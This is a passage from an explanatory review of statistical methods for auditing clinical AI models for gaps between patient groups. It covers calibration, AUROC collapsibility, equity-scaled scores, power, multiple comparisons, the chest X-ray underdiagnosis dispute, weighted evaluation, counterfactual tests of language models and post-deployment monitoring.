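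A well-calibrated model can look poorly calibrated in a small group. The most common summary, expected calibration error, sorts patients into bands by predicted risk and averages the differences between predicted and observed rates. *meval* (2025), which presents a statistical toolbox, notes that this number depends on sample size and is therefore unsuitable for comparing groups. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20% risk for everyone. In a group of 25, the observed rate will differ from 20% by about 6 points on average, just by chance. In a group of 2,500, it will differ by about 0.6 points, so the measured error is about ten times larger for the smaller group even though the model is perfectly calibrated for both.

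A good result on one metric is also weak evidence of a good result on another. In *KAISEN*'s simulations, recalibrating the model for each group reduced calibration error in 33 of 48 runs but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19.

### Why group AUROCs do not add up to the overall AUROC

Some metrics, such as the miss rate, are collapsible, meaning that the value for a whole population is a weighted average of the group values. If a model misses 30% of 50 ill patients in one group and 20% of 500 in another, it misses 115 of 550 overall, or 20.9%. The overall rate is close to the larger group's, but readers can calculate it from the group rates if they know how many ill patients each group has.

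Other measures are not collapsible. In an example from *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023), a drug's odds ratio is about 0.17 for men and women separately but 0.26 for both combined. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues address the problem for medical models in *Collapsibility of performance metrics in clinical predictive AI* (2026).

AUROC is not collapsible because it compares pairs of patients who may come from different groups. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) shows how to calculate the overall AUROC by averaging the results for every combination of groups, weighted by how often each occurs. In the example with halved risks, the four combinations are equally common.

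| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Probability that the ill patient ranks higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First group | First group | 0.825 |
| Second group | Second group | 0.825 |
| First group | Second group | 0.945 |
| Second group | First group | 0.630 |

The overall AUROC is the average, 0.806, which is lower than the AUROC in either group. The two group AUROCs are equal, so comparing them does not reveal the result in the last row. If the hospital used one ranked list to assign a limited number of heart ultrasounds, ill patients in the second group would often wait behind healthy patients in the first.

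In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct several examples, including an extreme one with three groups of patients, half of them ill in each group. Model A ranks patients perfectly within each group, but it scores everyone in the second group above everyone in the first, and everyone in the third above both. Model B is mediocre but treats all groups alike.

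| Patients tested | AUROC, model A | AUROC, model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one group | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Any two groups in equal numbers | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| All three groups in equal numbers | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Model A performs better than model B in every group and in every mixture of two groups, but worse when all three groups are combined. Model A would therefore be the better choice for ranking patients within one group, while a clinic with a single waiting list for everyone should get better results from model B.

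Such reversals also occur in real data, though perhaps not often in medicine. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared methods for detecting a language model's wrong answers on four tasks. In 239 comparisons, one method did better on every task, but in 66 of them the other method did better on some mixture of the tasks. All 66 reversals disappeared when the researchers converted each method's scores to ranks within each task, which suggests that the reversals occurred because scores ran higher on some tasks than on others. In a test with photographs divided into four groups, none of the 15 consistent winners did worse on any mixture of the groups.

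Calibration can mislead in a similar way. If two equally large groups have illness rates of 20% and 40%, a model that predicts a 30% risk for everyone is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 10 percentage points in each group.

### Equity-scaled AUROC

Luo and colleagues evaluated FairCLIP with equity-scaled AUROC, which resembles the score that Bhosale and colleagues used for FairLLaVA:

equity-scaled AUROC = overall AUROC / (1 + sum of the differences between the overall AUROC and each group's AUROC)

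The sum ignores the sign of each difference. A model keeps its full score only if its AUROC is the same overall and in every group. This makes models easy to rank, but a model can rank higher by levelling down, which means narrowing the gap by performing worse in the better-served groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Overall | Equity-scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
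| Model D | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.796 |

Model D ranks patients better than model C in group 1 and equally well in group 2, but model C gets the higher score. Choosing model C would make predictions worse for group 1 without improving them for group 2.

The problem with overall AUROC also affects the equity-scaled score. In the example with halved risks, both groups have an AUROC of 0.825 but the overall figure is 0.806, so the score is 0.777. The formula penalises a gap between the groups' AUROCs that doesn't exist. The model does treat the groups unequally, but a reader can't tell how from the score.

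Chance affects the score too, because small groups tend to have AUROCs further from the overall figure. Each extra group also adds a term to the sum. A study that divides patients into eight groups will therefore usually report a lower score than one that divides the same patients into two.

It is better to report each group's AUROC with its interval. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) counts a smaller AUROC gap as an improvement only if the overall AUROC stays within a margin set in advance. Ruling out levelling down would require that no single group's AUROC fall by more than the margin, a stronger requirement that the paper leaves for future work.

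### How uncertain a gap is

Take the miss rates of 30% among 50 ill patients and 20% among 500. The gap is 10 points, and its standard error is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 50 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 500) = 0.067, or 6.7 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −3 to 23 points. The data are compatible with both no gap and a gap of more than 20 points. An auditor could correctly report "no significant difference", but a hospital would be wrong to conclude from this that the model is fair.

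The 50 patients in the smaller group cause 93% of the variance in this calculation, so adding more patients to the larger group would hardly help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, an audit with equal groups needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² ≈ 290 ill patients per group

If 10% of patients have the disease, each group needs 2,900 patients. Detecting a gap half as large, between 30% and 25%, takes about 1,250 ill patients per group.

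With 50 ill patients in one group and 500 in the other, the chance of detecting a true 10-point gap is only about 32%. The measured gap would have to be at least 13 points to be significant. So if many audits of this size studied models with a true 10-point gap, most would find no significant gap and the rest would exaggerate it. Readers who saw only the significant results would overestimate how large such gaps are.

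Calculating the interval for the gap between two groups is more reliable than comparing the groups' separate intervals by eye. With 250 ill patients in each group, miss rates of 30% and 20% have 95% intervals of roughly 24–36% and 15–25%. These overlap, but the interval for the gap runs from 2.5 to 17.5 points, which excludes zero. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports that 20 of 21 pairs of subgroup intervals overlapped and rightly adds that this is not a test of equal performance.

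*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses more suitable methods. It compares each group with all the patients outside it, not with the whole test set, which includes the group. For rates such as sensitivity, it uses Wilson intervals, which remain reliable in small samples. If 15 of 50 cases are missed, the Wilson interval for the miss rate runs from 19% to 44%. For AUROC, it draws 1,000 bootstrap samples from the group and skips any that contain only ill or only healthy patients. If many samples are skipped, the group is too small for the audit. With three ill patients in a group, about 5% of the samples would contain none of them.

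When researchers can't get data from more patients, a statistical model may help them estimate performance in a small group. *Model-based metrics* (2021) proposes modelling how scores are distributed among ill and healthy patients and calculating the group's performance from those distributions. The estimates can be more precise than those from simple counts, but they depend on the model of the scores being correct.

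### Comparing many groups

An audit that makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap when none exists. The Bonferroni correction, which *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applies, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons a p-value has to be below 0.0025 to count as significant. The stricter threshold raises the number of ill patients needed in the worked example from 290 to about 550 per group.

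*KAISEN* uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict. The method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.10/20, and so on, and accepts every gap up to the last one that passes. This limits the expected share of false findings among the reported gaps, rather than the chance of any false finding. It is a reasonable choice for an exploratory audit, whose findings will need confirmation anyway.

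Reporting only the difference between the best- and worst-served groups creates the same problem, even though it involves no p-values. Suppose a model's true miss rate is 30% among ill patients in every group, and a study tests 50 ill patients from each. Chance alone would produce an average difference between the highest and lowest observed miss rates of about 7 points with two groups, 15 points with five and 22 points with 14. A study of intersectional subgroups will therefore tend to find larger gaps than a study of sex alone, even if the model is equally accurate for every group.

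### Reporting missing data by group

For a multimodal model, an audit should also report how many patients in each group have each type of data, and how well the model works with and without that data. Otherwise the audit can miss a gap that comes from unequal access to tests, as in the earlier example of insured and uninsured patients. It should also count the patients the developers excluded because their records were incomplete.

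These extra divisions make small groups even smaller. If 30 of 50 ill uninsured patients have a scan, only 20 are left for measuring how the model performs without one. A miss rate of 30% among 20 people has a margin of error of about 20 points in each direction. The audit should still publish the counts so that other hospitals can combine them with their own. Some hospitals can't do this because they don't have patients' group labels or because the law limits how they can use them.

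### An audit of three multimodal models

In *One Size Fits None* (2025), Roller, Hahn and colleagues audited three models that combined clinical text with other patient data. One model used MIMIC-III notes and vital signs from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital. The table gives its results for six groups in the test set. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is roughly the average positive predictive value as the threshold falls and the model flags more of the patients who died.

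| Patients | Number (deaths) | AUROC | AUPRC | 95% interval for AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 1,732 (193) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.59–0.72 |
| Women | 1,367 (166) | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.50–0.66 |
| White | 2,229 (253) | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Black | 270 (24) | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.23–0.63 |
| Asian | 61 (9) | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.26–0.94 |
| Hispanic | 106 (8) | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.43–0.99 |

The model seems to work best for Hispanic patients, but only eight of them died. Roller and colleagues tested four differences in AUPRC using 1,000 bootstrap samples and found only one significant, between White and Black patients. That result is borderline. They tested only whether the model performed worse for Black patients, and the intervals imply a one-sided p-value of about 0.05. The difference would probably not have been significant with a two-sided test or a correction for the four comparisons.

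AUPRC also depends on how common the outcome is. A model that guessed at random would score about 0.09 for Black patients and 0.11 for White patients, because those are the shares who died. This difference is much too small to explain the whole gap, but it makes the groups harder to compare. The gap in AUROC, which does not depend on the death rate in this way, was only 0.03. The AUPRC for Black women was lower still, at 0.36, and must have been calculated from fewer than 24 deaths.

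Another model predicted whether a transplanted kidney would fail within 360 days. AUROC was almost the same for men (0.95) and women (0.94), but AUPRC was 0.61 for men and 0.49 for women. Failures were slightly more common in the women's data, so a lower failure rate can't explain women's lower AUPRC. The test set's 43,945 predictions came from only 297 patients, 114 of them women. Predictions for the same patient are not independent, so treating them as if they came from separate patients would make the confidence intervals far too narrow. An auditor should resample whole patients in the bootstrap instead. Roller and colleagues did not test the differences between men and women for significance.

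The last model assigned emergency patients to four levels of urgency. It recognised 86% of the most urgent cases overall, 78% of those in children (14 of 18) and 67% of those in patients with no recorded age (4 of 6). When it labelled a patient most urgent, it was correct 27% of the time for men and 16% for women, but it recognised nearly the same share of the most urgent cases in both (87% and 85%). The 16% figure is probably lower because urgent cases were rarer among women. A manual check found that about 30% of the reference labels were wrong, so none of these comparisons is very reliable.

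Roller and colleagues argue that a model with unequal performance can still be useful if it comes with a document like the leaflet in a box of medicine, listing its results for each group and the make-up of its training data. They add that disclosure must not replace efforts to improve the model for the groups it serves badly. To help doctors, the leaflet would need to include the number of ill patients behind each figure, because a doctor who read only that AUPRC was 0.77 for Hispanic patients could trust the model too much.

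### Which gaps an audit can detect

*KAISEN* tested its audit on simulated patients, where the researchers knew which gaps existed because they had created them. They generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and compared groups by 15 attributes, including race, insurance and access to food. The gap in the table is the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. The detectable gap is the smallest gap that the audit would have an 80% chance of finding, given the number of ill patients in the smallest group.

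| Attribute | Average gap (points) | Ill patients in smallest group | Detectable gap (points) | Diseases with a significant gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance | 51 | 39 | 29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 | 9 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 | 123 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 | 30 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 | 149 | 15 | 0 of 16 |
| Race and insurance combined | 70 | 3 | 102 | Not tested |

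The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security but significant for fewer diseases, because the smallest racial group contained only nine ill patients. The age gap of 11 points was never significant, but the audit could reliably detect only age gaps of about 33 points or more. For 12 of the 15 attributes, the observed gap was smaller than the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect. The largest observed gap, for race and insurance combined, came from groups so small that a gap would have to exceed 100 points, the maximum possible, to be reliably detected.

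Publishing the detectable gap beside each result is simple, and it would let a hospital distinguish an audit that could have detected a gap but found little from one that could not have detected it. *KAISEN*'s formula is only a rough guide, though. It treats both groups as if they were as small as the smallest one, and it ignores false positive rates, which auditors can measure more precisely because most patients are healthy. This may be why the 9.5-point gap by disability was significant for all 16 diseases, even though the detectable gap was 17 points.

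*KAISEN* states that detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, although its simulation gives 73% power at that size. The estimate of 8,000 is plausible if about 16% of the patients are ill, since the standard formula requires about 1,250 ill patients per group. None of the simulated groups was that large, and half had about 300 patients or fewer.

The researchers chose how insurance, income and illness were related in the simulation, so its gap sizes can't be used as estimates for real hospitals. Small groups can mislead in real data too, because the problem depends on the number of ill patients.

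### Monitoring after deployment

A model that passes an audit may still fail later or in another hospital. *KAISEN* cites an outside validation of a commercial sepsis model widely used in US hospitals. The model ranked patients much less accurately than its developer had reported and missed a large share of sepsis cases at the recommended threshold. Gaps between groups can also widen over time, for example when a hospital changes how it records diagnoses or starts serving a different population.

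*KAISEN* monitors the gap with a method called CUSUM, which adds up small changes until they are large enough to trigger an alarm. After every 1,200 patients, the software measures the gap in error rates between people with private insurance and people who have Medicaid or no insurance. It then updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + current gap − usual gap − 0.005)

Suppose the usual gap is 0.20 and the alarm threshold is 0.31. If the gap widens to 0.30, the total rises by 0.095 with each batch and passes the threshold on the fourth. By then the model has scored 4,800 patients since the gap widened.

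The researchers simulated a model that began to miss more disease in patients who had Medicaid or no insurance. They ran the simulation 48 times at each of three alarm thresholds.

| Alarm threshold | Runs in which it detected the change | Average delay when detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 41 | About 1,800 patients | 59 |
| Medium | 40 | 3,000 patients | 27 |
| High | 38 | About 3,400 patients | 11 |

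A higher threshold greatly reduced false alarms but made detection slower and less certain. The average delays exclude runs in which the monitor never detected the change, so they make detection look faster than it was.

The errors depended more on which of the three simulated populations they came from than on the disease. At the medium threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one population and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The software set each threshold according to how much the gap normally varied, so the population with the noisiest data got the highest threshold, which made a real change harder to detect there. With only three populations, the exact pattern may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason not to copy an alarm threshold from one hospital to another.

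Small groups limit monitoring even more than a one-off audit, because each batch contains only a fraction of the patients. About 360 of the 1,200 patients in a batch had Medicaid or no insurance. If a quarter of them were ill, the miss rate would be calculated from only 90 people, and a rate of 30% would have a confidence interval extending more than 9 percentage points in each direction. A hospital could use larger batches to reduce this noise, but the model would then score more patients before anyone noticed a problem. Monitoring is also delayed by the wait for outcomes. A hospital cannot check a model that predicts readmission within 30 days until those 30 days have passed, and *KAISEN*'s count of patients does not include this delay.

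## How auditors find out what causes a gap

Even a well-measured gap between patient groups can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. The model may treat two groups differently, one group's disease may be harder to see, or the labels in the test data may be wrong. A 2026 review, *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, counted how often studies name each source of bias. Unrepresentative data accounted for 38% of mentions, algorithm design for 21% and labels for 19%. According to the review, these figures describe what researchers report, not how much each source contributes to a gap. Auditors have to test the model itself to find that out.

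### The underdiagnosis dispute

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained the same type of network separately on X-rays from MIMIC, CheXpert and the NIH collection, and on all three combined. They measured how often each network labelled ill patients "no finding", using one threshold for everyone. In MIMIC, this underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people on Medicaid and people under 20. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and the combined data. In the NIH data, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, although few patients were over 80.

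A model that was less accurate overall for these groups would also report disease in their healthy members more often. The networks generally did so less often, so the researchers concluded that they were selectively labelling these patients as healthy. The researchers suggested that the networks might be amplifying doctors' habit of underdiagnosis.

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the study could not establish this, partly because it used a single threshold. In CheXpert, 7% of White women over 40 have the label "no finding", compared with 21% of Black women under 40. As with CheXzero, a single threshold tends to produce more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis in healthier groups, the pattern Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found.

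The other part concerns the labels. The 2021 study split each dataset at random, so any kind of error in the training labels was also in the test labels. Suppose 400 of 1,000 women in a test set are ill, but 100 of those 400 are labeled healthy because doctors missed the disease.

| | Model that repeats the doctors' errors | Model that is always right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill women it really misses | 100 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
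| Ill women it appears to miss | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Healthy women it appears to call ill | 0 of 700 | 100 of 700 |

An auditor who trusted these labels would approve the model that repeats their errors and conclude that the correct model overdiagnoses women. The auditor can interpret the gaps as underdiagnosis only by assuming that the test labels are mostly right. But then the training labels are mostly right too, and could not have caused the model to underdiagnose.

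This is a strong argument against the claim that the models learned from doctors' mistakes, but it explains the gaps themselves less well. In the example, wrong labels make a good model appear to overdiagnose women. In the 2021 study, the groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis, which fits the single threshold better than it fits wrong labels.

Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, also objected to the study. Lee (2022) reports in the short news article *Diagnosis* that the original team agreed with several points, including those on differences in prevalence and the software that produced the labels. The team maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before doctors use the models.

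### Making the groups comparable

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, tested part of the objection. They trained networks on MIMIC and CheXpert and set the threshold so that 20% of all ill patients were underdiagnosed. They then resampled the test patients, repeating some and leaving out others, to balance the racial groups in size, age and disease prevalence.

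| Test data | Patients | Underdiagnosis, original | Underdiagnosis, resampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC | Black | 25% | 21% |
| | White | 19% | 20% |
| | Asian | 17% | 19% |
| CheXpert | Black | 23% | 20% |
| | White | 20% | 20% |
| | Asian | 20% | 20% |

The gap between Black and White patients fell from 6 points to 1 in MIMIC and from 3 points to 0 in CheXpert. The underdiagnosis rate counts only ill patients, so equalising the share of healthy patients could not have narrowed the gap by itself. The ill patients in the two groups must have become more alike, in age or in the diseases they had. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the ill patients their models missed were less likely than other ill patients to have fluid around the lungs. In MIMIC, 16% of Black patients' X-rays are labelled as showing this fluid, compared with 27% of White patients', so Black patients may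 more often have had diseases that are harder to see.

Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other hospital's patients. The gaps hardly changed, which they took as a sign that the gaps came from the test patients, not the training data. This evidence is weaker because doctors at both hospitals may underdiagnose the same groups, and the same software labelled both datasets.

Resampling did not remove the gap in detecting fluid. In CheXpert, the networks still missed 28% of cases in Black patients and 22% in White patients. In MIMIC, they missed 20% and 15%. The researchers conclude that the models are worse at finding fluid in Black patients. The CheXpert results support this, since AUROC was lower for Black patients (0.85 against 0.87). In MIMIC, however, AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients (0.90 against 0.89) and they had fewer false alarms, so a lower threshold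 for them could close the gap in missed cases.

The resampled results explain most of the racial gap in "no finding", but a hospital's actual patients are not resampled, so a model with a single threshold would still miss disease more often in its Black patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when disease is more common in some groups than in others. Resampling also cannot correct wrong labels. Bernhardt and colleagues note that the software's "no finding" labels matched radiologists' labels only moderately well (F1 score of 0.76). The same doubts apply to Yang and colleagues' audit of CheXzero, which used the same measure.

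How common a condition is may matter for other diagnoses too. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* (2026) describes an algorithm that underdiagnosed children from marginalised groups, although the original diagnostic measures had overdiagnosed children. The study suggests the algorithm failed some fairness tests because autism was so common in the sample.

### Weighted evaluation

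Pfohl and colleagues propose a more general way to make groups comparable by keeping every patient but counting some more heavily than others. In the earlier example of 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients, a model flags anyone whose X-ray shows fluid. It misses 60% of heart failure cases in younger patients and 14% in older ones. An auditor suspects that the gap arises because fluid is rarer in younger patients.

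To check, the auditor weights all 2,000 patients so that fluid is as common among them as among the younger patients. Each patient's weight is the share of patients with the same X-ray result who are younger. The weight is therefore 100/600 for patients with fluid and 900/1,400 for patients without it.

| X-ray | All patients | Weight | After weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid | 600, of whom 360 ill | 100/600 | 100, of whom 60 ill |
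| No fluid | 1,400, of whom 140 ill | 900/1,400 | 900, of whom 90 ill |

The model misses 90 of the 150 ill patients in the weighted group, or 60%, the same rate as among the younger patients. The whole gap therefore comes from the difference in how common fluid is.

Now suppose that many younger patients have a kind of heart failure that rarely causes fluid, so 20% of younger patients without fluid are ill instead of 10%. The model misses 180 of 240 ill younger patients, or 75%. The weighted miss rate for everyone is 71%, which leaves 4 points unexplained. This understates the problem because "everyone" includes the younger patients. If the auditor weights only the older patients to match the younger ones, their miss rate is 60% and the unexplained gap is 15 points. Pfohl and colleagues still generally compare with the whole population, because comparing two groups directly can give a few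 unusual patients very large weights.

This procedure is a test of conditional independence. It checks whether a patient's group provides any further information about the prediction and the illness once the auditor knows some other fact, called the control:

P(prediction, illness | control, group) = P(prediction, illness | control)

Once the auditor knows whether there is fluid, age adds no information in the original example, but it does in the modified one. A real audit also needs a confidence interval, because chance alone will produce some difference.

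Auditors can choose among three controls, and each answers a different question.

| Control | What it means if no difference remains |
| --- | --- |
| The model's inputs | The groups differ in their inputs, but the same inputs mean the same risk |
| The illness | The groups differ in how common the illness is, but it looks the same in both |
| The predicted risk | A given prediction means the same thing in both groups |

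Auditors can control for whether patients have the illness to explain a gap in overall accuracy or positive predictive value, but not a gap in miss rates, because a miss rate already counts only ill patients.

A bad model can still produce a result of zero. A model that ignored the X-ray and called everyone healthy would miss every ill patient in both groups, leaving no difference after weighting. The method is also much less useful when the inputs reveal the patient's group. If the control is a whole chest X-ray, from which a network can recognise sex almost perfectly, hardly any men have images that resemble the women's. The auditor then compares women with women and finds no difference. Controlling for a few recorded facts, such as age and type of scanner, avoids this problem but may leave out the real cause.

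Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on US census records, not medical images. In the census data, the inputs explained more of the racial differences when the model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

### When selection bias defeats the test

Weighting can only use the patients in the dataset. Suppose 1,000 insured and 1,000 uninsured patients have the same faint shadow on their X-rays, and 400 in each group have heart failure. The hospital keeps its insured patients but transfers half of the uninsured patients with heart failure to a public hospital, and their records are no longer in the dataset.

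| | Insured | Uninsured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True share who are ill | 400/1,000 = 40% | 400/1,000 = 40% |
| Share who are ill in the dataset | 400/1,000 = 40% | 200/800 = 25% |

A model that correctly predicts 40% for everyone would appear to overestimate the risk for uninsured patients. A model that uses insurance status to predict 40% for insured patients and 25% for uninsured patients would appear perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it would underestimate the risk of every new uninsured patient with this shadow. Weighting by the X-ray or by the predicted risk would not correct either mistake.

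Pfohl and colleagues worked out when this happens. If entry into the dataset depends only on the inputs or the patient's group, the best predictor that uses both remains equally calibrated across groups. If entry depends only on the illness, the predictions may be wrong, but a given prediction still corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. If entry depends on the illness together with the group or the inputs, as in the transfer example, equal calibration in the dataset does not guarantee equal calibration among the patients the model will serve. The auditor then needs outside information, such as the public hospital's records.

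### Removing or swapping one data type

In a multimodal model, auditors can also look for the data type that the gap comes from. The usual method, called ablation, is to remove one type at a time and measure the model's performance for each group again. If a model uses X-rays, clinical notes and blood values, for example, auditors would test it once without the X-rays, once without the notes and once without the blood values.

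| Data used | Insured patients missed | Medicaid patients missed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 12% | 20% | 8 points |
| Without X-rays | 18% | 27% | 9 points |
| Without notes | 15% | 17% | 2 points |
| Without blood values | 14% | 22% | 8 points |

The notes seem to cause most of the gap. Without them the model misses fewer Medicaid patients, so the notes were causing some of those misses. It also misses more insured patients, so deleting the notes would narrow the gap partly by levelling down. It would be better to find out what in the notes causes the misses, for example by removing only phrases such as "non-compliant".

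The result depends on how the auditor removes the data. Hiding the notes from a trained model tests what that model relies on, but the model may behave strangely if every patient in its training data had notes. Retraining without notes avoids this, but it produces a different model, which may have learned to get the same information from the X-rays.

Removing one data type at a time can also miss a cause that two types share. If both the notes and the X-rays reveal that a patient is on Medicaid, removing either one may leave the gap unchanged, so auditors need to test combinations too. Testing every combination is manageable with three data types, which have seven combinations, but much harder with ten, which have 1,023.

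Auditors can instead swap an input between patients, so the model still receives every type of input. For example, an auditor gives the model a Medicaid patient's X-ray and blood values with the note of a privately insured patient who has the same disease at the same stage. If the model now finds disease it had missed, the notes account for the difference. But the two patients may differ in other ways, so the new note may contradict the X-ray.

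### Searching for groups nobody named

All these tests start with groups the auditor has chosen, so they may not reveal failures in patients who share something nobody recorded. For example, a model may find most collapsed lungs in patients who already have a chest drain but miss many in patients who don't. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem "hidden stratification" in a 2020 paper.

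Software can search for groups of patients with many model errors in two main ways. If the records contain details such as age, ward and scanner, it can repeatedly split the patients by whichever detail best separates the model's errors from its correct predictions. If the details are missing, it can group images with similar internal features and look for groups with many errors. Someone then has to look at the images in these groups to work out what they share, which may be a drain, a pacemaker or nothing recognisable.

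A group found this way can explain a gap between groups that the auditor already knew about. Suppose a model misses 30% of disease on X-rays from portable machines and 10% on the rest. If 60% of ill Medicaid patients and 30% of ill insured patients have portable X-rays, the miss rates are:

Medicaid: 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 22%

Insured: 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 16%

The whole 6-point gap comes from the type of X-ray machine. An auditor could confirm this with a weighted evaluation that controls for machine type. The remedy would be to improve the model on portable X-rays.

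Any group found by a search still needs checking in new patients, because the worst of many groups can look bad by chance. If software examines 200 separate groups of 50 ill patients and the true miss rate is 20% in all of them, the worst group will typically appear to have a miss rate of about 36%.

### Changing only the stated race or sex

Auditors can run a more direct experiment on language models. In a counterfactual test, the auditor gives a model the same case several times and changes only the patient's stated race or sex. Any consistent difference between the answers must come from that change.

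*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) used 286 published quiz cases from the journal Radiology. The researchers wrote eight versions of each case, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. Three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) diagnosed every version from a written description of the images and, separately, from the images themselves. Each model did this three times with each of three prompt styles, giving 123,552 responses in total.

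| Comparison | Number made | Significant | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between racial or ethnic groups | 216 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Between men and women | 72 | 4 | 3.6 |

The results do not support the researchers' conclusion that the models showed racial and sex biases. The researchers made 288 comparisons at the 5% significance level and found 14 significant differences, about as many as would be expected by chance if the models had no bias. They chose not to correct for multiple comparisons, to avoid missing real differences, and acknowledge that this may overstate the bias. The differences were also small. In one of the significant results, GPT-5 diagnosed 48.4% of cases correctly when the patient was a Black woman and 51.0% when she was a White woman (p = 0.0496).

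Horiuchi and colleagues also suggest that asking the models to think step by step may reduce bias, since none of the 96 comparisons with that prompt was significant. But about five of the 96 should be significant by chance alone, and the other prompts gave no clear evidence of a bias to reduce.

The study also allows a comparison between data types. GPT-5's accuracy fell from about 81% to 50% when the image replaced the radiologist's written findings. Four of the significant racial differences occurred with the written findings and six with the images. Chance would produce about five in each, so the experiment does not show a bias in either.

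It also does not prove that the models are unbiased. The cases had been online for years and were probably in the training data. A model that has memorised a case may give the same answer whatever the patient's race, which would hide a bias that affects new patients. A difference in answers between races would not always be a bias either, because some diseases are more common in some groups.

### Teams of models in emergency triage

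*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) found a more consistent effect. The researchers asked teams of five agents, all copies of one model, to rate the urgency of 120 MIMIC-IV emergency cases from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The agents first answered separately, then discussed the case for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers. The researchers tested five models and four ways of arranging the discussion, such as letting every agent read all the others' answers or passing answers along a chain.

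In all 20 combinations, the team rated patients as more urgent on average when the case described them as Black rather than White. The gap ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 levels. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving one patient in 20 up by one level. The 20 results are not independent, because the combinations share the same cases.

The researchers then tried to remove the gap at different stages. The table averages their results over the 20 combinations.

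| Stage or change | Average gap (levels) |
| --- | --- |
| Agents' separate answers | 0.044 |
| Team's decision | 0.044 |
| Final step told to be fair | 0.045 |
| Race words removed before the final step | 0.044 |
| Every agent told to correct its own bias | 0.071 |

Removing race words before the final step made no difference, because race had already affected the agents' urgency ratings. An auditor would be unlikely to find this cause by reading the agents' explanations. In a further test, the researchers examined 1,983 explanations from cases in which the two versions led to different decisions, and none mentioned race. Comparing accuracy would not reveal the cause either, since the average error was almost the same for both versions.

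Wang and colleagues also argue that the arrangement of the discussion determines how the bias changes, and that every model has at least one arrangement that amplifies it. The evidence for this is weak. The agents give their separate answers before any discussion, so the arrangement cannot affect those answers. Yet for one model, Mistral, the gap in them ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four arrangements. Random variation of that size could explain most of the differences between arrangements. On average, discussion did not change the gap.

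Their proposed remedy gives each agent a version of the case with a different stated race, such as Black, White or none. When all the agents could read each other's answers, the gap between the agents given the Black and White versions shrank by 67% to 94%, partly because agents tend to converge when they see other answers. The researchers acknowledge that removing race from the case at the start eliminates the gap, with similar accuracy. This simpler fix would be enough if the stated race were the only problem, but it would not help if other details revealed the patient's race.

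### What a changed word leaves unchanged

Other details in a patient's record can affect a model's answer more than race does. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes an experiment by Jarrett and colleagues with real emergency records from two US hospitals. They paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, though only one later got worse, and asked models which patient to see first. Then they added one detail to the record of the patient who got worse.

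Across 221,556 comparisons, adding the patient's race, language or insurance caused no consistent harmful change. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department made the models switch to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording for the same fact. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also investigates whether stigmatising language in notes affects models' decisions.

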